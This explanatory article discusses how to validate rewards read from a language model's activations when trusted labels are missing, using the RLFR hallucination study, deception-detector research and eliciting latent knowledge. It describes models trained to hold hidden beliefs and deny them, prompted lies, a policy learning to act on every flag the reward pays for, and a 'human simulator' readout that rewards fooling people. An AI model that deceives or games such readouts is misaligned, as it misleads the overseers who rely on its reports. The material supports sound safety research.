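# Validating rewards read from a model's internal activations when ground truth is missing

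## Rewards read from a model's internal activations

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then, usually, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for example from a person who compares two answers or from a test that a computer program passes or fails.

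Some recent methods compute the reward from the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an answer. A detector can turn these numbers into a score for some concept, such as whether a claim is true or whether a text is deceptive. With that score as the reward, training no longer needs an outside judgment of every answer, which is most appealing where such judgments are scarce or do not exist. But checking that the detector measures the right thing seems to require the missing judgments.

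### Activations, probes and labels

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

A readout is a score for a concept computed from activations. The commonest kind is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. The simplest version, a linear probe, has the form

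score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To fit the probe, researchers collect many texts, obtain a label for each ("true claim", "false claim") and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. The large model itself stays as it was. Whoever supplies the labels is the grader, which can be a person, another model or a program. A trusted label is one that people have reason to accept on grounds independent of the readout. What the readout is meant to measure is its target.

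Probe quality is often measured by AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A probe is well calibrated if its scores match how often the claims are positive. For example, about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 should be positive. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since dividing all its scores by ten would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration. Both measures compare the probe with labels, not directly with the truth. If the labels come from a grader with a systematic blind spot, a high AUROC partly reflects how well the probe has copied that blind spot.

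Reinforcement learning needs slightly more machinery. Call the model in training the policy, π. Given a prompt x, it samples an answer y and receives a reward R(x, y). The procedure then moves the model's weights in the direction

(R(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over many samples. The gradient term points towards making y more likely. The bracket settles the sign and the size of the move. The baseline b(x) estimates what the policy usually earns on this prompt, so an answer that beats the usual becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less so.

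A probe can replace either term in that bracket, but only a probe that replaces R is a readout-based reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe for the baseline, for which developers often train a second model as large as the first. The reward still comes from a program that checks the answer. The probe predicts the baseline for one answer from the activations behind a second, independent answer to the same prompt, so the baseline does not depend on y. Such a baseline averages out of the update because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so a bad probe makes training noisier but does not change the expected update. When a probe replaces R, its mistakes become part of what the policy learns.

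### Why take the reward from inside

One reason to read rewards from activations is to save money. Reinforcement learning uses millions of rewards. A judge that searches the web takes seconds and costs cents per answer, whereas a probe needs only activations that a forward pass through the model already produces.

The other motive is that a model may represent information that its output does not reliably express. There is decent evidence that activations carry more information than the output shows. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared linear probes with measures of uncertainty in the model's output on Longfact++, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89 on two Llama models, while the output measures reached only 0.68 to 0.75. The comparison is not quite even, because the probes were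 trained on labelled examples, while measures such as perplexity (how improbable the model's words are under its own predictions) need no such training.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Predictions made before the model had written any of the solution were moderately successful, and at the end of the answer the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8. They then set to zero the 1% of coordinates in a single layer that mattered most to the probe. For one such layer, this reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing a random 1% did no damage. They describe the result as preliminary, but it is the right sort of experiment, because a probe that predicts well shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

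Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, suggests some reasons why a model would leave useful information unused in its web article *Features as Rewards*, and presents them as conjectures. Much of what people ask of a model is fiction, so the model may not treat the task as factual recall. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence. The machinery that checks a fact may also be poorly connected to the machinery that writes the sentence.

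Another argument for reading rewards from activations, independent of cost, is that two different internal processes can produce the same text, and any judge of the text must then give them the same reward. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls this problem "textual reward aliasing" and addresses it with a reward model of about 46 million parameters that scores patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The paper uses this score to supplement a reward for the outcome, not to replace it.

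### Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards

The fullest worked example is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from a research team at Goodfire. The team set out to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), where "feature" means a concept encoded in the model's activations.

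The first step is to label factual claims. Gemma answered about 21,000 Longfact++ prompts four times each, with instructions to be specific and dense with facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then extracted every checkable item (names, dates, numbers, citations), about 65 per answer. It used web search to label each claim as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. It checked every claim twice, and claims with conflicting labels went into the last category. Of 4.97 million claims, 65.5% were labeled supported, 22.9% not supported and 11.6% lacking sufficient information.

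For each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, Gemma then received a prompt saying that a grader had flagged the claim and asking it to maintain, correct or retract it. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, Gemma had credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with twelve World Series titles and corrected the number to seven. Gemini, again using web search, graded untrained Gemma's attempts and found that only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error. Retractions passed 69.4% of the time, as they are easier and only require the model to withdraw the right claim.

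Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. One locates claims in running text, another estimates whether a located claim is a hallucination, and the other two grade repairs, one for corrections and one for retractions. None of them is linear. The probe that locates claims is a four-layer transformer (the architecture language models use), and the others use attention to pool activations from many tokens. Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as very limited in what they can express, and rely on this limit to keep them from learning odd solutions. The probes are tiny next to a model with 12 billion parameters, but a small transformer trained on millions of labels can learn to compute some answers itself. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than a linear probe's that the model had already represented the answer.

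Training then runs as a loop:

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of Gemma, writes answers to training prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes those answers, and the first two probes, applied to its activations, flag claims with a hallucination score of 0.7 or more.
3. For each flagged claim the procedure samples 32 candidate repairs.
4. The frozen copy processes the repairs too, and the correction probe or the retraction probe scores each one.
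5. The procedure subtracts the average reward of the 32 from each and updates the policy.

Each step uses 32,768 repairs, and the run lasted 360 steps.

The frozen Gemma, prompted as a judge, screens each repair before the probe's score is used. An illegible repair receives −0.2, and one that is vague or whose action does not match its declared type receives 0. A repair that passes receives the probe's score, clipped between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they can receive at most 0.65. An adjustable penalty also pushes the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions, because the policy could otherwise learn to retract everything.

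The frozen copy addresses a well-known worry, stated in the LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. In RLFR, the policy can influence its score only through the words it writes, because the activations come from a model that training does not change. After training, the reward probes selected repairs just as well from the policy's own activations as from the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but the policy's word-by-word predictions had moved very little from Gemma's, and a model that has barely changed cannot show whether a probe would survive a larger change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes the same point about other checkpoints.

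### The results, and what the 58% consists of

The probe that classifies claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. Real use is harder because the probe must work on the trained policy's activations and on claims that another probe has extracted from the text. In that setting, with a threshold of 0.7 and repairs inserted into the answer, 85% of the flagged claims were hallucinations according to the grader (precision 0.85), and the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations the grader found (recall 0.56). When repairs were kept out of the text, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

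The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. It applies to the trained policy together with its detection apparatus, with the best of 32 candidate repairs chosen each time. The policy alone accounts for much less, as the paper's counts per answer make plain (averages over three runs):

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
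| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after credit for successful repairs | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10 points come from a change in the model's own habits, which is in a sense a side effect, since the reward is given for repairs and not for first drafts. The 35 points arise because the model continues more carefully after a correction interrupts its answer, and because later claims no longer build on the early mistake. Much of this comes from the interruption itself, since untrained Gemma with the same detectors and inserted repairs already achieves an overall reduction of about 31%. The last 13 points come from counting a false claim as gone when a correction or withdrawal immediately follows it, even though the claim is still in the answer.

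That final credit already subtracts the damage done. The detector wrongly flagged just under one supported claim per answer. Untrained Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these claims, while the trained policy maintained practically none. The reward rules explain this well enough, because maintaining a claim earns nothing while an acceptable correction earns at least 0.1. The policy has learned to act on practically every flag, including the false alarms. In about 3% of answers, the repairs disrupted the text. When asked about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy at one point wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

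Two comparisons test whether the readout added anything beyond the labels. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate its own repairs in words from 1 to 10 and picked the highest-rated of 256. This fixed or retracted about 22% of the correctly flagged hallucinations, while picking by probe fixed or retracted about 34%. The paper's text gives the gap as nearly 15 points, but its results table gives nearer 13. The probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded repairs and the verbal judge on none, so not all of the gap is knowledge that Gemma had but could not express. In a fairer comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data behind the two reward probes. This reduced hallucinations by 39.4% with inserted repairs, but did not improve the model's first drafts. Although they evaluated only one such run, the result suggests that turning the labels into a reward produced a gain that fine-tuning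 on the same data did not.

Computing rewards from activations over the first 300 steps cost an estimated $3,818 (12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each). Using Gemini with web search as the reward instead would have cost $344,064 (32,768 repairs per step for 300 steps, at $35 per thousand searches). The claim that the readout is about 90 times cheaper comes from these two figures. Goodfire puts the full 360 steps at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's larger sum for rewards alone. The comparison counts only search fees for Gemini, so it understates that bill, but it also leaves out the cost of the labels. Verifying five million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the repairs took some 660,000 more. At the same price, with one paid search per request, the labels would cost about $58,000. Including them reduces the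 saving from ninetyfold to five- or sixfold for a single run, though further runs with the same probes would raise the ratio again.

### The same grader at both ends

Gemini produced both the labels used to train the probes and the labels used to count the trained policy's hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation reuses the labelling pipeline, so most labels are consistent "by construction". The 58% reduction is therefore a reduction in claims that Gemini rejects. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of plausible but false citation, the probe learns to pass it, the policy earns rewards for writing it, and the evaluation counts it as supported. No figure in the results would reveal this shared error, a mistake that two measures make on the same cases for the same reason.

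How much this matters depends on how good Gemini is with a search engine, and for dates and names it is probably quite good. Its verdicts rest on web pages rather than Gemma's activations, which gives them the independence a trusted label needs. The team also checked more than 500 random examples by hand with their own searches, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini, which a sceptical reader would want to know first. Gemini also judged the blind test of overall quality, in which the trained policy won 50.9% of comparisons against the original.

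Two details of the scoring could make the results look better than they are. First, when a probe flagged a claim that matched no hallucination on Gemini's list, the evaluation asked Gemini about that claim directly and counted the flag as correct if the verdict was "not supported". This is reasonable because the first pass can miss hallucinations, but only the probe's detections are rechecked, so the step can only raise precision. Second, only claims marked "not supported" count as hallucinations, and undecided claims do not, so a policy that replaced refutable falsehoods with statements nobody can check would also appear to improve. The number of claims per answer hardly changed (63.6 before training and 63.4 after, with no repairs inserted), so the policy did not simply make fewer claims, but it may have made vaguer or more obscure ones.

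Prasad and colleagues define open-ended tasks as those where checking is too expensive or infeasible. RLFR deals with the first kind, because hallucinations in encyclopaedic answers can be checked and five million labels were available to buy. The experiment shows that a probe can spread the cost of a grader over a long training run. For tasks where no grader exists at any price, it offers an analogy that needs separate evidence.

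### A fact about the world or a belief of the model

The paper describes its probes both as reading the model's "belief" about a claim and as predicting whether the claim is factually valid. These are different targets, as one of the graded examples shows. Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the year was 2019. Gemma may have learned the wrong date, so that the claim matched everything it represented about the merger, or it may have had no date and produced one to complete the sentence. The claim is labeled "not supported" either way, which is correct in both cases if the target is factual validity. But if the target is belief, the two cases need opposite labels, and no web search can tell them apart.

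The 0.94 measures how well the probe predicts facts as Gemini judges them, which doesn't establish that the probe reads Gemma's beliefs. The probe sees only Gemma's activations, so it must predict truth from something Gemma represents, and Gemma's confidence in the claim is a plausible candidate. But activations also encode the type of claim being made, and some types are wrong more often than others. A probe could learn that exact page numbers in citations are usually invented, and score well against web-checked labels without reading Gemma's confidence in the particular citation. Evidence that the model itself uses what the probe reads, which Xu and colleagues sought by zeroing coordinates, would strengthen the case that the probe reads beliefs. Prasad and colleagues note in their background section that such interventions support a stronger claim than prediction does, but the main checks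 on their own probes (AUROC, calibration and a look at scores across sample text) test only prediction.

The distinction may not matter much for reducing hallucinations, because a user who wants correct dates does not care whether the probe found a doubt or a statistical regularity. It is essential for detecting deception, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. A lie detector must therefore target the model's beliefs, and it should pass a model that sincerely repeats an error. Labels from a fact-checker would train the detector to penalize honest mistakes and to accept statements that the model believes are false but that happen to be true.

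The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the policy, the model being trained. The two models are identical at the first step, but after 360 steps the score describes how the original model represents the trained model's text. That is acceptable if the target is a fact, since any model with the relevant knowledge can be used to read the text. If the target is what the trained model believes or intends, the activations come from the wrong model.

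## Why checking the reward seems to need the missing labels

Goodfire could buy labels for Gemma's claims, so its team could measure how well the probes worked. Readout-based rewards are more attractive where nobody can buy labels, but there a short argument seems to rule out validation altogether:

1. Developers reward the model with a readout on cases for which they have no trusted labels.
2. To validate the readout on those cases, they must compare its scores with trusted labels for those cases.
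3. If they had such labels, they could use them as the reward and would not need the readout.

If all three premises hold, a readout-based reward is either unvalidated where it matters or unnecessary.

To see why Premise 2 requires the same cases, suppose two readouts give identical scores on every easy case and opposite scores on every hard one. They have the same accuracy, AUROC and calibration on the easy cases, but they can't both be right about the hard ones. No number of labels for easy cases can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires either an assumption about how hard cases resemble easy ones or another kind of evidence.

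### Three reasons for missing labels

Premise 1 is true of many proposed uses, but "no trusted labels" can mean quite different things.

**Cost.** Anyone can check a date with a web search, but few developers would pay for twelve million searches.

**Competence.** No available grader may be able to judge the case, for instance when a model proposes a proof that no mathematician can follow.

The reward may be meant to measure an internal state of the model, such as a belief or an intention, which outsiders can't observe or find by searching the web.

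More than one of these problems can affect the same reward. A reward for honest research reports, for example, would depend on scientific claims that few people can check and on whether the model believed what it wrote.

### Expensive labels

Where cost is the only obstacle, premise 3 is false. A reward needs a score for every answer, whereas a validation needs enough labels to estimate how often the scores are wrong. If a readout has precision p and a developer labels n randomly chosen flagged cases, the standard error of the estimate is

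√(p(1 − p) / n).

The formula does not include the number of rewards. With p = 0.85 and n = 1,000, the estimate is accurate to within about two percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the readout goes on to score ten thousand answers or ten million. Goodfire's run used about 11.8 million rewards, so a thousand labels would be about one for every 12,000 rewards. At the team's assumed search price, with one search per label, those labels would cost $35.

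A sample like this supports a claim about the average case at the time of sampling. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the readout, a thousand random labels have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such an answer. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake, so answers that exploit the flaw may not stay rare. Both limits are reasons to collect more labels or choose them better, but they don't make checking the reward circular again.

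### Questions that no grader can settle

Paying for labels does not help when nobody is competent to judge. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives some examples of statements that are hard to label: that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment, that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition, and that France is hexagonal. The obstacles differ. Caesar had some motive that historians can no longer verify, whereas France is only roughly a hexagon, and no further research would change that. A developer cannot buy even a small sample of trusted labels in any of these cases, so premise 3 does no harm to the argument here, even though anyone who had the labels could use them.

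A probe can be trained and tested on statements that people can label with confidence, but Levinstein and Herrmann object that these statements are unrepresentative, even if every label is correct. Among them, the true statements are nearly the same as those that are "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these properties would pass the test but diverge from the truth on disputed questions. If some labels repeat popular errors, a probe for common belief would even score better than a probe for truth.

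They also found that probes failed on much simpler material. Using activations from LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, they trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated science statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18%. When they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

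Levinstein and Herrmann concede that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, and the model they tested is old. But they could diagnose the probes' failure on negated statements only because they knew the correct answers. They would not have noticed the same failure on questions without known answers, such as those about the minimum wage.

Premise 2 is a practical problem for researchers who study methods for tasks beyond human ability. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) simulate such tasks by hiding the labels of a hard task during training, then score each method against those labels. They point out that real tasks beyond human ability would not come with labels to score against. None of the methods they tried was reliable on their harder datasets.

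Still, the target in these cases is a public fact. A prediction turns out to be true or false, and a proof that mathematicians can't check today may be checkable with a year's work or a formal proof checker. More time and effort can often make up for a lack of competence, so a developer has more options than the argument suggests.

### Why beliefs and intentions are hard to label

Even the easy cases are hard to label when the label describes a model's internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To apply that label, a grader has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, but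 a transcript that looks deceptive can usually be explained more simply.

One such explanation is habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the better explanation. They think that a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

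Fiction can also make it hard to label an answer as honest or dishonest. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, where there has been an incident that the President must not discover. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure and described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK's rules count this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real, because it wrote the reply as a story. When they asked Gemini for the most likely job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it very often named AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

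A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and the model later claimed to be Qwen. They conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case the claims were false but sincere. Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas in the MASK scenarios a single request to stop roleplaying almost always worked. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that Gemini was just obeying instructions. The claims look like lies, and if they were, they would be convenient for testing a detector because nothing in the text reveals the lie.

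These puzzles reflect a general difficulty in attributing mental states. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two can often infer the third. We know that animals want food and safety, so their actions reveal something about their beliefs. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, its only actions are further statements, so when it contradicts itself, an observer has no independent behaviour from which to tell which statement it believes.

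Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models have beliefs, arguing that the models only predict the next word. If they were right, a readout of belief would have nothing to measure, and there would be no labels to be missing. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, so whether a model does it is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the claim that a model trained to predict words cannot represent the world. These replies keep the question open, which is all a developer of readouts needs at this stage, but the developer still lacks labels.

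### Attempts to get the labels anyway

To detect lies rather than deception, a grader need not establish a plan to mislead, but must still know what the model believes. Lies are also the wrong target for some purposes. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss.

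A more direct approach is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is about as clear as possible. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that every positive example will then contain written deceptive reasoning. A probe that detects only such wording would look as good as one that detects deception, until a model deceived without writing down its intention.

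*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to build labelled examples. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. Some of the models, for example, treat the user as a woman but claim to have no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the chain of thought clearly showed the belief. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so the reasoning might itself be a habit. To check, they set new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as translating into French a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a hidden belief about gender behaved as intended in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on a newer one. Even a model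 that holds the belief could score below 100%, because many of the tasks allow a good answer that ignores it.

Earlier test models do worse by this standard. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and, for most, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. The team report in their LessWrong post on *Did you lie?* that the ordinary version of this model, which has no hidden objective, admitted to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

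Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still partly circular. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the method can produce only lies that some method can detect. Because they selected transcripts by their reasoning, their results favour a judge that reads reasoning over probes that read activations from outside it. A separate model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance), while the better of two activation probes reached 0.65. Still, the problem is smaller than it first appears, because one source of evidence can supply labels for testing another. Only lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or in behaviour on other tasks remain untested.

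### Evidence other than labels

Premise 2 has gone mostly unchallenged so far, but agreement with labels is not the only evidence about a readout, and for internal states it is not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the second point with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are the opposite of what he believes. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate predictions from a model's activations without reading the model's own view.

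There is no link to the uncle's conduct, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Labels are directly relevant to the first condition. Researchers can test the second by altering the activations and observing what changes, as Xu and colleagues did when they set coordinates to zero. They can run such an experiment on a hard case without knowing the right answer to it.

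These experiments would rule out one rival explanation, but not all of them. A representation of what most people believe is useful to a model that predicts human writing, and altering that representation would also change the model's answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a related problem. A model can represent what a character in a text knows, perhaps in much the same form as its own knowledge, and a probe may find the character's knowledge instead. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues list findings that would make them more optimistic about one family of label-free methods. One is evidence from the model's internal mechanisms that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. Such a finding would help show what the readout measures without itself being a set of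 labels for hard cases. They tried to think of ways to search for knowledge that is specifically the model's own, but failed.

### The experimenters' regress

Physicists have faced a similar circular problem. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar was detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day, far more than cosmological theories allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. But Weber criticized all six, and his critics found fault with five of them, according to Feiten's slides *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*.

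The sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenters' regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but physicists were building detectors to find out whether the correct result was "waves" or "no waves". The regress arises only when the correct result is unknown. Collins had also studied attempts to copy a type of laser, and in a passage that Franklin quotes in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he wrote that there was never any doubt about when one was working.

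Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibrating the bars with electrostatic pulses in place of gravitational waves. Their own detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins answers that one can always dispute whether the substitute resembles the real signal. One physicist did, because a pulse acts on only one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. In Collins's view, Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the calibration.

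Prompted lies are a substitute signal of this kind. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on their trained liars. It also did badly when they only prompted a model to keep the secret about gender, so the type of lie seems to matter as well as whether it was prompted or trained.

The philosopher Allan Franklin, Collins's main critic, defends calibration as a reasonable way to validate an instrument independently of how anyone interprets its results. He also says the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Collins himself wrote that the assumption behind calibration is usually too trivial to notice. Collins also denies arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. His evidence includes physicists who judged rival experiments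 by reputation, nationality and laboratory size, but as Feiten objects, their use of bad criteria does not prove that there were no good ones.

Franklin's defence is of limited help with deception detectors, because their substitute signals are as contestable as Weber's. Perovic (2017) gives a more useful reply in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. At the collider, physicists calibrate and measure with closely connected procedures, so calibration is not independent of the results. Perovic argues that no regress follows, because it is too crude to picture an instrument and a result as each other's only support. Scientists have many partial checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes several, including reproducing a known artefact and eliminating other explanations one by one. Scientists also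 came to trust thermometers before anyone had a true temperature to compare them with.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general rule, although a readout is exempt only if it passes actual checks. Training also changes a model in whatever direction raises the readout's score, a problem Weber's bar did not have, because gravitational waves do not change in response to the detector.

| Why labels are missing | Where the argument is weak | Responses |
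|---|---|---|
| They cost too much | Premise 3: a few labels can validate a readout without replacing it | Label a random sample of the cases that the readout scores, and repeat during training |
| No grader is competent | Premise 2: other evidence counts, and some labels may come later | Extrapolate from easy cases; build known-answer tests; wait for outcomes; test for consistency; compare several imperfect measures |
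| The target is an internal state | Premise 2, but the evidence must also tie the readout to what the model believes or intends | Alter activations and observe behaviour; set tasks that require the belief without mentioning it; train models to hold known beliefs |

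## Validating on easy cases and extrapolating to hard ones

A developer without labels for hard cases can test a readout on easy ones and assume that its accuracy carries over. A more demanding test is to fit the readout on the easiest cases and evaluate it on the hardest ones that people can label. If the readout does badly, that is a reason not to use it on the unlabelled cases, though passing the test doesn't prove that it works on them.

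### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of difficulty and sort the labelled cases by it.
2. Fit the probe on the easiest cases, for example the easiest quarter.
3. Freeze the probe, along with its layer, any rescaling of the activations and the threshold above which a case counts as positive.
4. Score harder cases that had no influence on steps 2 and 3.
5. Plot accuracy against difficulty.

Step 1 assumes that the chosen measure of difficulty tracks whatever makes the unlabelled cases hard. Researchers have used very different measures. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ranked sums by the size of the smaller number and questions about cities by population, counting small towns as harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six human measures, such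 as school grade level, and one based on a model's loss. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item-response theory to estimate how hard each question is, based on which language models answer it correctly.

Questions that are hard for a grader are not always hard for the model. Most graders may not know where a small town is although the model does, and a readout is useful in such cases. If a question is hard for the model, its activations may contain no answer, in which case accuracy will fall however good the probe is. When the frozen probe fails on hard cases, the developer can train a second probe directly on labelled hard cases to test whether the activations contain the answer. If the second probe does well, the information was present and the frozen probe failed to detect it.

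Freezing only works if no earlier choice depended on the hard labels, and it is easy to break this rule when choosing a layer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize unanswerable questions and tested them on other datasets. They decided beforehand that transfer had failed if the mean AUROC on other datasets was 0.65 or less, or if it dropped by 0.20 or more. Four of six models failed when they chose the layer with the best average within-dataset performance across all four datasets, and all six failed when they chose it using only the training dataset.

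The threshold has to be checked separately, because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If scores between 0 and 1 were all halved on hard cases, a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of those cases. Rewards often use the score directly, without a threshold, and then the same shift would change the reward the policy receives.

A classifier that uses only the words of each case is also a useful baseline. Two of the datasets that Kamiński and colleagues used mix ordinary trivia with questions nobody knows the answer to, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on one of these datasets, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe that transferred equally well might be responding only to the style of the questions.

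Finally, each point on the plot needs enough cases. With 200 cases per level and accuracy near 85%, each point is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which could hide a slow decline.

### Two readouts that agree on every easy case

Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised the main objection to this procedure in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a planned series of actions. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", a readout that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

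The reporter trains on simple scenes because people can label them, but two very different reporters would match every label. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They agree as long as people judge the scenes correctly. When a plan fakes the video too well for anyone to notice, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A reward based on the human simulator would therefore reinforce plans that fool people.

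Some invented numbers show how little the easy cases help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that training has produced the direct translator and a 0.3 probability that it has produced the human simulator. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(results | direct translator) / P(results | human simulator).

The readout then answers 10,000 easy cases correctly. Both hypotheses predicted exactly that, so the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 0.7.

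Suppose the developer obtains ten hard cases with trusted labels. The direct translator would be right on 95% of such cases and the human simulator on 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the direct translator by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Ten correct answers multiply the odds by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

| Correct out of ten hard cases | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the direct translator |
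|---|---|---|
| 10 | 613 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 32 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

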